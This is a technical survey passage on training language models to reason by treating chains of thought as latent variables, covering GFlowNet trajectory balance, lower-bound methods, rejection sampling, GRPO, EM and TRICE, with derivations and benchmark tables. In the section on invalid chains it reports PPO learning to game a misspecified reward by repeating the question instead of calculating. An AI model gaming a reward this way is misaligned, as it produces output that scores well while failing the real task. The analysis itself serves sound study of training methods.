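A balance loss sets one equation per chain, and the right sampler satisfies all of them. The source of the training chains only determines which equations training checks, and how often. Whitammer and colleagues describe choosing a source as choosing weights for many separate objectives. If the network is flexible enough to satisfy every equation, the weights don't affect the solution, so any source with full support will work. Otherwise, the source influences which errors remain.

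Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own chains, so training on chains from another source b requires multiplying each chain's term by the importance weight q(Z)/b(Z). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that the resulting gradient estimates usually have high variance. If q gives each token in a 100-token chain a probability 10% higher than b does, the chain's weight is nearly 14,000, so a few chains can dominate a batch.

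Chains from other sources also reveal errors that don't show up on the sampler's own chains. One example is the sampler that draws chain 1 with probability 4/9, chain 2 with probability 5/9 and chain 3 never. If it estimates the normalizer as 0.27, its trajectory balance loss on its own chains is exactly zero, although the true normalizer is 0.36. Adding chain 3 from another source makes the loss infinite. A real language model gives every chain some probability, but the sampler is unlikely to draw a chain with probability one in a billion during training.

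Hu and colleagues draw each batch of chains from the current sampler, the same sampler with its token probabilities flattened or sharpened, and a replay buffer of up to 50 past chains. In the experiment on labeling film reviews, the buffer keeps the chains with the highest rewards, so a rare good chain stays available for many updates.

The buffer can also hold seed chains before training begins. For the film reviews, Hu and colleagues gave the base model a label and prompted it for reasons that fit. For arithmetic, they supplied 50 correct calculations, so the sampler did not learn its method from questions and answers alone. Without these seeds, accuracy on three-number sums was 22.6% instead of 95.2%. The theory requires only that good chains have some probability, but in practice some have to appear during training.

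The buffer ranks samples by reward, so its quality depends on the quality of the reward. In arithmetic, the base model sometimes gave wrong calculations a very high probability, so Hu and colleagues put three worked examples before the question whenever they computed the reward. The sampler was given only the question. Adding the examples changes the posterior, because the base model's prior and likelihood now depend on them.

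Reward temperature changes the target more explicitly. Raising the reward to the power 1/T flattens the target when T is above 1 and sharpens it when T is below 1. Hu and colleagues start with T a little above 1, where high-reward chains dominate less, and lower it over the first 100 to 150 steps. T ends at 1.0 for film reviews, 0.85 for stories and 0.5 for arithmetic. Only T = 1.0 makes the target the posterior. A temperature of 0.5 squares the reward, which in the three-chain example changes the target from (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) to (0.32, 0.50, 0.18). The chance of a right answer drops slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, because squaring the joint probability also squares the prior, which is low for chain 3. Sharpening therefore helps only if the chains most probable under the base model are also good ones.

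When the chains come from the sampler itself, the squared loss has the same gradient as reverse KL, so the sampler tends to settle on a few kinds of chain. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) shows how to replace reverse KL with another divergence and still train on chains from any source with broad enough support. Let Δ be log q(Z) − log π(Z), the sampler's error on a chain. The squared loss, Δ²/2, penalizes errors in both directions equally, while the paper's loss for forward KL is Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1. If the sampler produces a chain a hundred times too rarely, the forward KL loss is about 94, but if it produces the chain a hundred times too often, the loss is only about 3.6. The squared loss is about 10.6 in both cases. In tests that included language models, samplers trained with losses of this kind produced more varied samples.

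These losses also need the normalizer, which can be estimated by averaging log R(Z) − log q(Z) over a batch of chains for the same question. Fawkes and Hartford say that the developers of the large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a related loss, with the batch's average reward as an estimate that takes less computation.

### A lower bound on the answer's probability

Zhou and colleagues start from a different aim, which is to raise p(Y|X), the model's probability of a right answer averaged over its own chains. They work with its logarithm. For any sampler q, the sum over chains can be written as an average over the sampler's output, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This gives the evidence lower bound:

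log p(Y|X) ≥ Σ q(Z) · log p(Y|X,Z) − KL(q‖p(Z|X))

The first term rewards chains that lead to the answer. The second penalizes the sampler for producing chains that differ from those the model would generate from X alone. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the reverse KL divergence KL(q‖p(Z|X,Y)), so the bound is tight when q is the posterior.

In the three-chain example, the left side is log 0.36, or −1.02. With the prior as the sampler, the penalty is zero and the bound is −1.18. The gap between the two, 0.16, is the prior's reverse KL from the earlier table. A sampler that writes only chain 3 is 90% accurate, but its bound is −2.41 because the model rarely writes that chain.

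Drawing K chains at a time and averaging before taking the logarithm tightens the bound:

log p(Y|X) ≥ E[ log (1/K) Σ p(Zk,Y|X)/q(Zk) ], where the sum runs over K chains from q

With the prior as the sampler, two chains raise the bound from −1.18 to −1.11, and it approaches −1.02 as K grows. When training the model that answers questions, the gradient of this bound gives each chain a weight proportional to

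[p(Zk|X)/q(Zk)] · p(Y|X,Zk)

The first factor corrects for chains that the sampler generates too often or too rarely, so an imperfect sampler does less harm than it would if the model copied the sampler's output.

That correction is hard to use with long chains. If the two models' token probabilities differ by 1% on average over 2,000 tokens, the ratio is about two in a billion. Zhou and colleagues therefore use its geometric mean per token, here 0.99, though they acknowledge that this is biased. With numbers like these, the mean barely differs between chains, so the weight depends mostly on the second factor, the chance that a chain leads to a right answer.

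Zhou and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct answer after each chain by letting the model answer several times and counting the right answers. If only one string counts as right, it is better to use the model's probability for that string, which has no sampling noise. But a correct answer may have many forms, and a randomly chosen one may be a form the model never uses. They prove that counting has the lower worst-case variance once the accuracy after a chain is at least one divided by the number of acceptable forms.

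### A sampler that sees the answer

Zhou and colleagues use the sampler only during training. It takes the question and an answer hint, which may be the reference answer or a rewording of it, and writes reasoning chains. These chains train a second network, the reasoning model, which sees only the question. After training, the reasoning model handles new questions without the sampler. Hu and colleagues instead use the sampler itself to write chains for new questions.

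Maximizing the lower bound over q minimizes reverse KL. In pilot experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that this worked badly. They attribute this to the sampler failing to make real use of the hint and collapsing into shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the chain. A chain that states the answer makes the answer very likely, so the first term of the bound is high. The penalty term should offset this, but it may not be large enough. If such chains make up 5% of the posterior, a sampler that writes nothing else can have a reverse KL of only log 20, or about 3, and its own output contains no better chain to learn from.

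That sampler has infinite forward KL. Training by forward KL requires samples from the posterior. Zhou and colleagues approximate these by drawing M chains from the reasoning model without the hint and weighting each by its probability of leading to a correct answer. The sampler learns to reproduce these weighted chains when given the hint. Because the reasoning model was not given the hint, the chains cannot contain an answer copied from it, though they may contain a lucky guess.

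The protection limits what the sampler can learn from hard questions, where a hint should help most. If the reasoning model is right 10% of the time and answers once after each of eight chains, there is a 43% chance that all eight answers are wrong. All the weights are then zero, and the sampler learns nothing from the batch. Training on other questions may still teach it to use the hint well on hard ones, but the derivation does not cover this generalization.

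In practice, Zhou and colleagues used a simpler procedure than the full scheme. They ran one round, in which they trained an initial reasoning model and the sampler, then had the sampler write eight responses per question for the final model. In their main experiments, they kept only the highest-weighted response and the dataset's original worked solution. They used all eight weighted responses only in smaller tests with 1,000 questions. The main results are therefore better evidence about training on selected answer-aware chains than about the multi-sample bound.

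### What rejection sampling and reinforcement learning aim at

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a fixed model writes chains and answers, and a second model, which may start as a copy of it, learns to imitate the chains that led to right answers. Write P for the fixed model's accuracy on a question, which is the same as p(Y|X), and π for its posterior over chains. A chain enters the training data with probability p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z), so the expected gradient for the learner q is

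Σ p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z) · ∇log q(Z|X) = P · Σ π(Z) · ∇log q(Z|X) = −P · ∇KL(π‖q)

The first step uses Bayes' rule to write the joint as P times the posterior. The second holds because π is fixed, so only the −log q term of the forward KL depends on the learner's weights. Training ascends this gradient, which reduces the forward KL to the posterior.

Zhou and colleagues derived this result and a similar one for reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. There, the learner writes its own chains, and the objective is its accuracy, P = Σ q(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z). Differentiating with respect to the learner's distribution over chains gives

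∇P = Σ q(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z) · ∇log q(Z|X) = −P · ∇KL(π_q‖q), with π_q held fixed

The target π_q is the posterior with the learner's current distribution as the prior. Each update moves the learner toward this posterior, but it also changes the target, which stays fixed in a single round of rejection sampling.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, draws a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A reward of 0 or 1 has standard deviation √(P(1−P)), and dividing P by this gives the weight

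P / √(P(1−P)) = √(P/(1−P))

Zhou and colleagues' formula omits GRPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update. Both weights rise with accuracy, and each is nine times as large at an accuracy of 0.9 as at 0.1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these methods are biased toward easy questions.

The weight is not the whole update, however. On an easy question, the learner is already close to its posterior, so the KL gradient is small. A simple case shows how the two effects combine. Suppose every chain leads either always or never to the right answer, and a single parameter, the log-odds of writing a good chain, determines P. The KL gradient then has size 1 − P, and the update is the weight times this amount:

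| Accuracy P | Weight, 0/1 reward | Weight, GRPO | Update, log-probability objective | Update, 0/1 reward | Update, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

In this case, the easy and the hard question receive equal updates under both forms of reinforcement learning. Maximizing log p(Y|X), where every question's KL has weight 1, gives the hard question an update nine times as large as the easy one's. Reinforcement learning is biased toward easy questions relative to that objective, but this does not mean that easy questions dominate the updates. The bias matters when questions compete for limited capacity or training stops early, but it does not change the optimum if the network can fit every question separately.

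A partial reward for correct formatting adds a second target. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 for anything else. Zhou and colleagues show that the gradient then splits into two terms. One favors chains that lead to right answers and has weight 0.9 · P, where P is the probability of a right answer. The other favors chains that lead to well-formatted answers and has weight 0.1 times the probability of correct formatting. If the learner is right 1% of the time and formats its answer correctly half the time, these weights are 0.009 and 0.05, so it mostly learns to format its answer correctly.

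### Where matching and maximizing part

In the three-chain example, the target changes with each round of reweighting if the previous posterior becomes the new prior and the likelihoods stay fixed at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Rounds | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.417 | 0.450 | 0.64 |
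| 3 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.633 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.90 |

Posterior matching reweights the chains once, while reward maximization repeats the reweighting until all the probability is on chain 3. Each round after the first counts the same answer again as if it were new evidence, so the result is no longer the posterior under the original base model. The repetition increases accuracy but reduces variety. If the base model's likelihoods are wrong and a nonsensical chain has the highest one, repeated reweighting puts all the probability on that chain, whereas the posterior keeps some on the others.

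Most reinforcement learning of language models includes a penalty that limits this drift. The learner maximizes the average reward r minus β times its reverse KL from a reference model. Fawkes and Hartford give the solution, which is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). With the prior as the reference and log p(Y|X,Z) as the reward, it becomes

q(Z|X) ∝ p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z)^(1/β)

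With a penalty of β = 1, the objective is the evidence lower bound, and maximizing it gives the posterior. Setting β = 1/2 gives the second round of the table, and as β approaches 0, only chain 3 remains. These results require the reward to be the logarithm of the likelihood. If the reward is the likelihood itself, as when one averages a 0-or-1 reward over answers, β = 1 gives an accuracy of only 0.42, and no β reproduces the posterior in this example.

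The table also shows a run of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for fitting models with latent variables. The expectation step computes the posterior over the latent variable under the current model. The maximization step changes the model to make the sampled latent values and the observed data more probable. If only the prior over chains can change, the maximization step sets it equal to the posterior, which completes one round of the table. EM never lowers the probability of the observed answer, and here that probability rises to 0.90. A single expectation step is therefore posterior inference, while running EM to convergence on one question maximizes reward.

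Hu and colleagues describe GFlowNet training as the expectation step. In the film review experiment, they also tried one maximization step, fine-tuning the base model on chains from the trained sampler and the correct labels. This step changes the base model, which until then was the fixed reference that defined the posterior.

Practical versions of EM often sharpen the expectation step too. In *PromptCoT 2.0*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use EM to write new mathematics and programming problems, with a list of concepts as X, a rationale as Z and the finished problem as Y. Their sampler proposes eight rationales for each known problem and learns from the one with the highest joint probability. They derive the posterior as the ideal target, but choosing the best of eight aims at the posterior's most probable value. With eight draws from the prior in the three-chain example, this rule would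 pick chain 2 about 94% of the time and chain 3 almost never, although their posterior probabilities are 5/12 and 1/4.

The outcome changes if training can also alter the likelihood, as it can when one network writes both the chain and the answer. An unrestricted maximization step would then make the right answer certain after every chain. All the likelihoods would be 1, so further reweighting would change nothing, and the chain probabilities would stay at their first posterior (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) with perfect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues note that this optimum is usually unattainable, because it requires the right answer whatever the chain contains. A network that moves partway toward it gains less from concentrating on the best chain, but its answers also depend less on the chain's content.

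## Few-example experiments with a six-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They ran their main experiments on an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, using between ten and about a thousand training examples. The paper is listed with an honorable mention in *Oral 4D*, a May 2024 session at the machine learning conference ICLR. Current models can classify film reviews and add small numbers without special training, so these experiments now matter mainly as evidence about the training method.

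### Random integers

The simplest experiment has no hidden text. The prompt reads "The following is a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100", and the model should produce every integer equally often. Before training, the KL divergence from the model's output to the uniform distribution was 3.37. A model that chose evenly among only three or four of the 101 integers would have about the same divergence.

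Hu and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reward-maximizing reinforcement learning method. The model learned to write valid integers, but its distribution over them stayed heavily skewed. If every valid integer earns the same reward, the expected gradient does not favor moving probability from a common integer to a rare one.

GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 0.0000975. Hu and colleagues plot 512,000 draws from the trained model. In a sample of that size, even a perfectly uniform sampler over 101 integers would show an average divergence of about 100/(2 · 512,000), or 0.0000977. If the reported figure comes from those draws, the trained model is indistinguishable from a perfect sampler.

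The loss can therefore reach its target when there are only about a hundred short outputs and training can sample each one many times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning would also work here, because uniform samples are easy to get.

Models other than GPT-J also show this skew. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random integer from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. Instruction tuning seems to be part of the cause, since *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that tuning made number choices less uniform in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison.

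### Continuations and missing sentences

Two experiments with GPT-2 models tested the loss on ordinary prose. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write the sentence following a prompt by sampling from a sharpened version of its own distribution. This task has no answer Y, so it tests sampling rather than reasoning. Hu and colleagues drew eight sentences per prompt and kept the most probable. At low temperatures, these sentences were more probable than those from the best standard method, diverse beam search, which looks for several dissimilar high-probability sentences at once. With five times as many candidates, beam search matched the model's sentences in probability, but its sentences were still less varied.

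In the other experiment, the sampler sees both X and Y. Each story has five sentences, and the sampler writes the fourth from the first three and the last. The base model was too poor at evaluating stories to define the reward, so Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the story collection. They then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. The sampler scored 0.184 on BERTScore, which measures similarity to the original sentence, compared with 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. Their slides also give an AI judge's coherence ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. These were 3.4 for the sampler, 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting, while the original sentences averaged 4.3.

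The prompted model was also given the ending, but the sentences it produced often didn't fit. In one story, Jasmine has no pencil and finally decides not to do her homework. Prompting produced several sentences in which somebody brings her a pencil, while the trained sampler produced "She searched everywhere for a pencil". Part of the gain may come from format, because many of the baselines' samples run into a second sentence and break off, while most of the sampler's end after one.

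### Reasons for a label

The film review task is closer to reasoning. SUBJ is a dataset of sentences about films, each labeled subjective (an opinion) or objective (a fact about the film). The prompt has the form "This review is [Z], so it is [Y]", where the reason Z has at most five tokens. The sampler receives only the review. At test time it writes ten reasons, the base model gives an answer after each, and the majority answer becomes the prediction. Without training or examples, the base model scored 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

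| Test accuracy (%) | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet sampler without seed reasons | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| The same, with one reason and no vote | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.4 |

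Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to give the label directly. The sampler beat it by 7.1 points with 10 labels and 12.0 points with 20. The 10.9-point gain with 10 labels cited in the paper's introduction is for the two-stage version in the fourth row.

With 50 labels, the sampler no longer had an advantage. Supervised fine-tuning rose sharply to 89.7% accuracy, and the sampler was 2.0 points behind, though this gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the sampler's results over three runs. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning can change how the model maps a review to a label, while the sampler uses the base model's fixed probabilities for each label given a reason. Fine-tuning the base model as well removed that restriction and raised the sampler's accuracy to 89.9%.

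The comparison has other weaknesses. For supervised fine-tuning, the reported variation comes from starting weights and batch order, so it does not include the effect of which ten reviews were labeled. GFlowNet training also processed twice as many sequences per update as supervised fine-tuning, for at least as many updates. The 81.1% score was not especially high for so few labels. *Revisiting Self-Training for Few-Shot Learning of Language Model* (2021) reports 88.3% and 90.0% on SUBJ for two methods that fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, with 16 labels per class. The second method also used unlabeled examples.

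The last two rows of the table show that the sampler's whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning depended on the seed reasons, which the base model wrote with access to the label. Removing them lowered the sampler's score by 6.7, 12.4 and 10.7 points at 10, 20 and 50 labels. Without them, the sampler was level with supervised fine-tuning at 10 and 20 labels and 12.7 points behind at 50.

Averaging over reasons mattered much less. When Hu and colleagues also replaced the vote with a single reason, accuracy fell by a further 0.8, 2.8 and 1.6 points. They did not test using only one reason while keeping the seeds, so the vote may help more when the sampler is better.

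These results do not separate the effect of the seeds from that of the loss, which would require a control that trains the model only to imitate the high-reward reasons in the buffer. *GFlowPO* (2026) includes such a control for a related task, in which a GFlowNet searches for good prompts. Training the model to imitate the replay data, with more weight on high-reward prompts, scored 74.4, while GFlowNet training on the same data scored 80.2. Without a mechanism that retrieves useful earlier prompts, the scores were 73.3 and 75.2. The GFlowNet loss can therefore improve on imitating the buffer, but how much depends on the rest of the system.

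### Arithmetic with a calculator

The largest gains were in arithmetic. The questions are additions and subtractions of small numbers, such as 9 + 4 − 8. Whenever the model writes an equals sign, a calculator evaluates the preceding expression and inserts the result. The calculator accepts only two numbers at a time, so the model has to break the problem into steps, first 9 + 4 = 13 and then 13 − 8 = 5.

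Hu and colleagues trained on 1,000 questions with answers and 50 further examples with worked chains, all with three or four numbers. They tested on new questions of the same lengths and on questions with five numbers. Every method could use the calculator.

| Test accuracy (%) | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Prompting, 20 worked examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
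| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet sampler, 50 seed chains | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler, 25 seed chains | 48.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| GFlowNet sampler, 10 seed chains | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet sampler, no seed chains | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

On five-number questions, the sampler was right more than three times as often as the supervised fine-tuned model. These questions are out-of-distribution only in length and use the same operations as the training questions.

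The sampler's procedure became less reliable as questions got longer, even allowing for the extra steps. Three numbers require two calculator calls, four require three, and five require four. If the calls succeeded independently, the sampler's scores would imply a success rate per call of about 98% for three numbers, 91% for four and 80% for five. If the three-number rate had held, the sampler would have scored about 91% on five-number questions. Most of the errors that Hu and colleagues list are copying mistakes. For 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9, for example, the sampler left out a 9 and arrived at 5 instead of 14. In other cases it copied the wrong number or the wrong sign.

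Seed chains mattered even more here than in the film review task. Without them, the sampler did no better than the untrained model on four- and five-number questions, and worse than PPO at every length. PPO learns only from its own current output, so it had no buffer of worked chains. The gap between the sampler's 95.2% and PPO's 30.6% therefore reflects differences in both training data and objective.

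However, the sampler did more than copy its seeds. With only ten of them, it scored 52.3% on four-number questions, compared with 19.6% for supervised fine-tuning on calculator sequences. The gap presumably comes from the 1,000 questions that had answers but no worked chains, which supervised fine-tuning on chains cannot use.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can use the answers. Hu and colleagues discuss methods of this kind and expect them to generalize poorly when good reasoning chains are hard to find, but they did not include one in the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the answers were useful, but not that matching a posterior was the best way to use them.

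### When the reward favors invalid chains

Hu and colleagues blame PPO's poor results partly on the reward. The base model, they write, "cannot distinguish good rationales from bad ones". PPO learned to write text that earned a high reward without ever calling the calculator. Their appendix gives three examples, each with the log reward of PPO's invalid text and of the sampler's correct chain, which takes one operation at a time (for the first question, 1 − 9 = −8 and then −8 + 8 = 0):

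| Question | PPO's text | Log reward, PPO's text | Log reward, correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | −13.17 | −27.75 |
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 | −11.72 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 | −7.99 |

Hu and colleagues' slides show the first question as 1 − 9 − 8, with the same two rewards. If that version is right, PPO repeated the question, as it did in the second example.

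These numbers are a problem for posterior matching too. In the first example, the ratio of the invalid text's posterior probability to the correct chain's is

exp(−13.17 + 27.75) = exp(14.58) ≈ 2.1 million

An exact posterior sampler would write the invalid text about two million times as often as the correct chain for the first question, and about 11,000 and 870 times as often for the other two. A question can have several correct chains, for instance with the steps in a different order, but in the first example their combined reward would need to be about two million times that of the listed chain to outweigh the invalid text.

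The final reward temperature of 0.5 squares the reward, which makes the problem worse. If the values in the table are rewards before squaring, the final target favors the invalid text by more than four trillion to one.

This happens because of how the reward combines the prior and the likelihood. The prior favors the invalid chain because the correct chain is longer, so its prior is a product of more probabilities below 1, and because language models readily repeat text they have just read. The likelihood favors the correct chain, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the base model is certain of the right answer after a correct chain and guesses among 30 plausible answers after an invalid one. The correct chain then gains log 30, or about 3.4, in log reward. To also overcome a net deficit of 14.58, the base model would have to give the right answer a far lower probability after the invalid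 chain than a blind guess would.

This is misspecification, which better sampling cannot correct. Hu and colleagues report that adding three worked examples when computing the reward helped "to some extent".

If these examples are typical, a sampler that answers 95.2% of three-number questions correctly cannot be close to its target. The test procedure doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Hu and colleagues sampled at a low temperature and combined ten outputs, which would make a dominant invalid text even more dominant. The examples may be extreme because they serve to illustrate PPO's failures. But the model can repeat any question, and even the smallest of the three ratios gives the correct chain only about 0.1% of the posterior.

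The seed ablations also suggest that training did not reach the posterior. Seeds change where training starts but not the reward, so samplers trained with and without them have the same target. Yet their accuracy differed by up to 12 points in the film review task and 73 points in arithmetic, so at least one sampler in each comparison must have been far from the target.

Hu and colleagues suggest that good chains are too hard to find without seeds. Given the rewards, it is also possible that the unseeded sampler found the texts that the posterior favors. Comparing the average rewards of the seeded and unseeded samplers' outputs would test this. If the unseeded sampler's average were higher, its low accuracy would not be due to a failure to find high-reward chains.

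Three things probably contributed to the arithmetic result: the seed chains showed the sampler a correct procedure, the balance loss and the 1,000 answers trained the sampler to apply it to new questions, and training ended before the sampler had moved to the invalid texts with higher rewards. A minimum length of five tokens may have helped by excluding some of the shortest texts. If the replay buffer ranked chains by reward, as it did in the film review task, it would not have given lasting protection, because a high-reward invalid text would eventually have replaced a seed.

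### The argument from robustness

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that matching the whole distribution makes the sampler robust to errors in the reward, because it keeps the sampler from collapsing onto a single kind of high-reward text. They cite Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), which proves that reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are, also maximizes reward in the worst case over a certain set of changes to the reward.

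For a sampler that chooses one chain, the argument rests on an identity for the entropy H(q):

H(q) = min [ log Σ exp(Δ(Z)) − Σ q(Z) · Δ(Z) ], where the minimum is over all functions Δ and the sums are over Z

Imagine an adversary who lowers the log reward of each chain from log R(Z) to log R(Z) − Δ(Z) and pays log Σ exp(Δ(Z)) for doing so. The posterior maximizes the average log reward plus the entropy, and the maximum is log C(X). Combining this with the identity shows that, whatever change the adversary makes, the posterior's average log reward is at least

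log C(X) − log Σ exp(Δ(Z))

This bound is useful when the reward is slightly wrong, but it is too weak to help in the first arithmetic example. Consider only the invalid text and the correct chain, and suppose that the true log rewards are the base model's values swapped, −13.17 for the correct chain and −27.75 for the invalid text. Then Δ is 14.58 for the invalid text and −14.58 for the correct chain, and the adversary's penalty is about 14.58. Since log C(X) is about −13.17, the theorem guarantees an average of at least −27.75, which a sampler would achieve even if it always wrote the invalid text.

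*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any set of possible rewards, there is some reward for which entropy-regularized learning gives the best worst-case policy. The proof constructs this reward from the solution to the worst-case problem, so one has to solve that problem before one can write the reward down. The theorem does not imply that a language model's joint probability is the right choice of reward.

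Posterior matching is still less extreme than reward maximization because it leaves some probability on every chain. That can matter when the bad chains are only a few times more probable than the good ones, but it has no practical effect when they are two million times more probable. The difference between the two targets therefore cannot explain why the sampler did so much better than PPO on questions like these.

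### What happens with more training

If incomplete convergence helped, further training should eventually reduce accuracy. Miller's (2024) master's thesis, *Diversity Seeking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provides a rough test. Miller applied the same loss and reward to Mistral-7B on GSM8K, without a calculator. The training set had only 16 questions, and the buffer began with their worked solutions.

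Miller evaluated the three checkpoints with the best validation loss, and their accuracy varied widely. At temperature 0, accuracy was 26.8% before training, 26.9% after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), 16.5% after 23 and 21.0% after 30. At temperature 0.8, it was 23.1% before training, 26.6% after 10 epochs and 17.5% after 23.

A misspecified reward would produce this pattern, but Miller attributes the decline to the general instability of reinforcement learning, and overfitting to 16 questions could also explain it. Comparing the base model's rewards for the early and late chains would help distinguish these explanations, since the worse chains should earn more only if the reward is misspecified.

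Direct evidence also shows that the loss can fail to reach its target for reasons unrelated to the reward. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, tested Hu and colleagues' loss and their reward-ranked buffer on a one-billion-parameter model. The task was to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. All the solutions can be listed, so the sampler's output can be compared with the true target. Only 22.9% of the sampler's expressions equaled 24. Plain trajectory balance scored 100% but produced only about five different solutions, while Hu and colleagues' loss found more than 300.

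Wang and colleagues traced the low accuracy to the probability of stopping. In Hu and colleagues' loss, the stopping probabilities at two prefixes appear only as a ratio. If all of them shrink by the same factor, the ratios stay the same and the loss hardly changes, but the sampler keeps generating past the point where it should stop. In the test, the average log-probability of stopping was about −80 where the expressions ended. A variant that starts every comparison from the beginning of the chain and learns the normalizer raised accuracy to 99.9%.

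The problem also appeared in larger models. When Wang and colleagues used the original loss to train models to write molecules, 31% of the outputs were valid at three billion parameters, 39% at eight billion and 80% at 32 billion. Hu and colleagues limited reasons to five tokens and calculations to twenty, which would have reduced the damage from any such drift in their experiments. Even so, a low value of this loss is weak evidence that a sampler has matched its posterior.

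Hu and colleagues say that finding good chains is still an open problem, especially when the chains are complex, and that their method does not address hallucination or miscalibration. In their slides, they add that training is slower than supervised fine-tuning and produces a separate model for each task. They had resources only for models of up to six billion parameters, but expected their conclusions to hold for larger ones. They argued that larger models might benefit even more, because reward maximization and supervised fine-tuning become harder to optimize when a large model has little data.

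## Benchmark comparisons on larger models

Later experiments use models with up to 235 billion parameters, but they also change the method, so each tests only part of what Hu and colleagues proposed.

### Posterior samples from a stored chain

In the same year as Hu and colleagues, a group at Google applied the latent variable model to PaLM 2, a larger network. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, describe a method called TRICE, which maximizes log p(Y|X) averaged over the training questions. They let the chain settle the answer, so the likelihood is 1 for a chain that ends in the right answer and 0 for any other. The posterior is then the prior restricted to right chains, and the gradient for one question is an average over it:

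∇log p(Y|X) = Σ p(Z|X,Y) · ∇log p(Z|X), summed over Z

TRICE samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It stores one reasoning chain for each training question. At each step, the current model generates a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on the stored chain. If the model solves a question with probability P, a replacement takes 1/P attempts on average, so the stored chains for hard questions tend to be the oldest and the least typical of the current model.

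To reduce noise, Phan and colleagues subtract a control variate, a term whose average is zero:

update = ∇log p(stored chain|X) − β · ∇log p(new chain|X)

β is the model's average accuracy on the other questions in the batch. With β = 0.9, a correct new chain becomes the stored chain and gets a weight of only 0.1. If the new chain is wrong, the model moves toward the stored chain with weight 1 and away from the new one with weight 0.9. The noise shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

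Without the stored chain, this rule would be ordinary reinforcement learning with a baseline, which weights each question's KL gradient by P. The rule uses the stored chain when the new one fails, which adds the missing weight of 1 − P. Every question then has equal weight, provided the stored chains are good posterior samples.

The 0-or-1 likelihood also removes much of the difference between matching and maximizing. In the three-chain example, repeated reweighting kept shifting probability toward chain 3. But if every chain leads to the right answer either always or never, the first round removes all the chains that never do, and later rounds change nothing. Expectation-maximization on a single question then ends at the initial model's posterior.

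### Results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard

Phan and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and tuned a short sequence of vectors placed before the question. They tested on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most of which had 150 training and 100 test questions. One baseline was the self-taught reasoner (STaR), an earlier method that trains a model for many steps on a fixed set of its own correct reasoning chains. Another, rejection sampling, drew four new chains per question and learned from the correct ones. The table gives accuracy for the single most likely chain and for a vote over 40 sampled chains.

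| Accuracy (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, one chain | BIG-Bench Hard, vote | GSM8K, one chain | GSM8K, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 70.4 | | 19.4 | |
| Human-written chains | | | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 62.1 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
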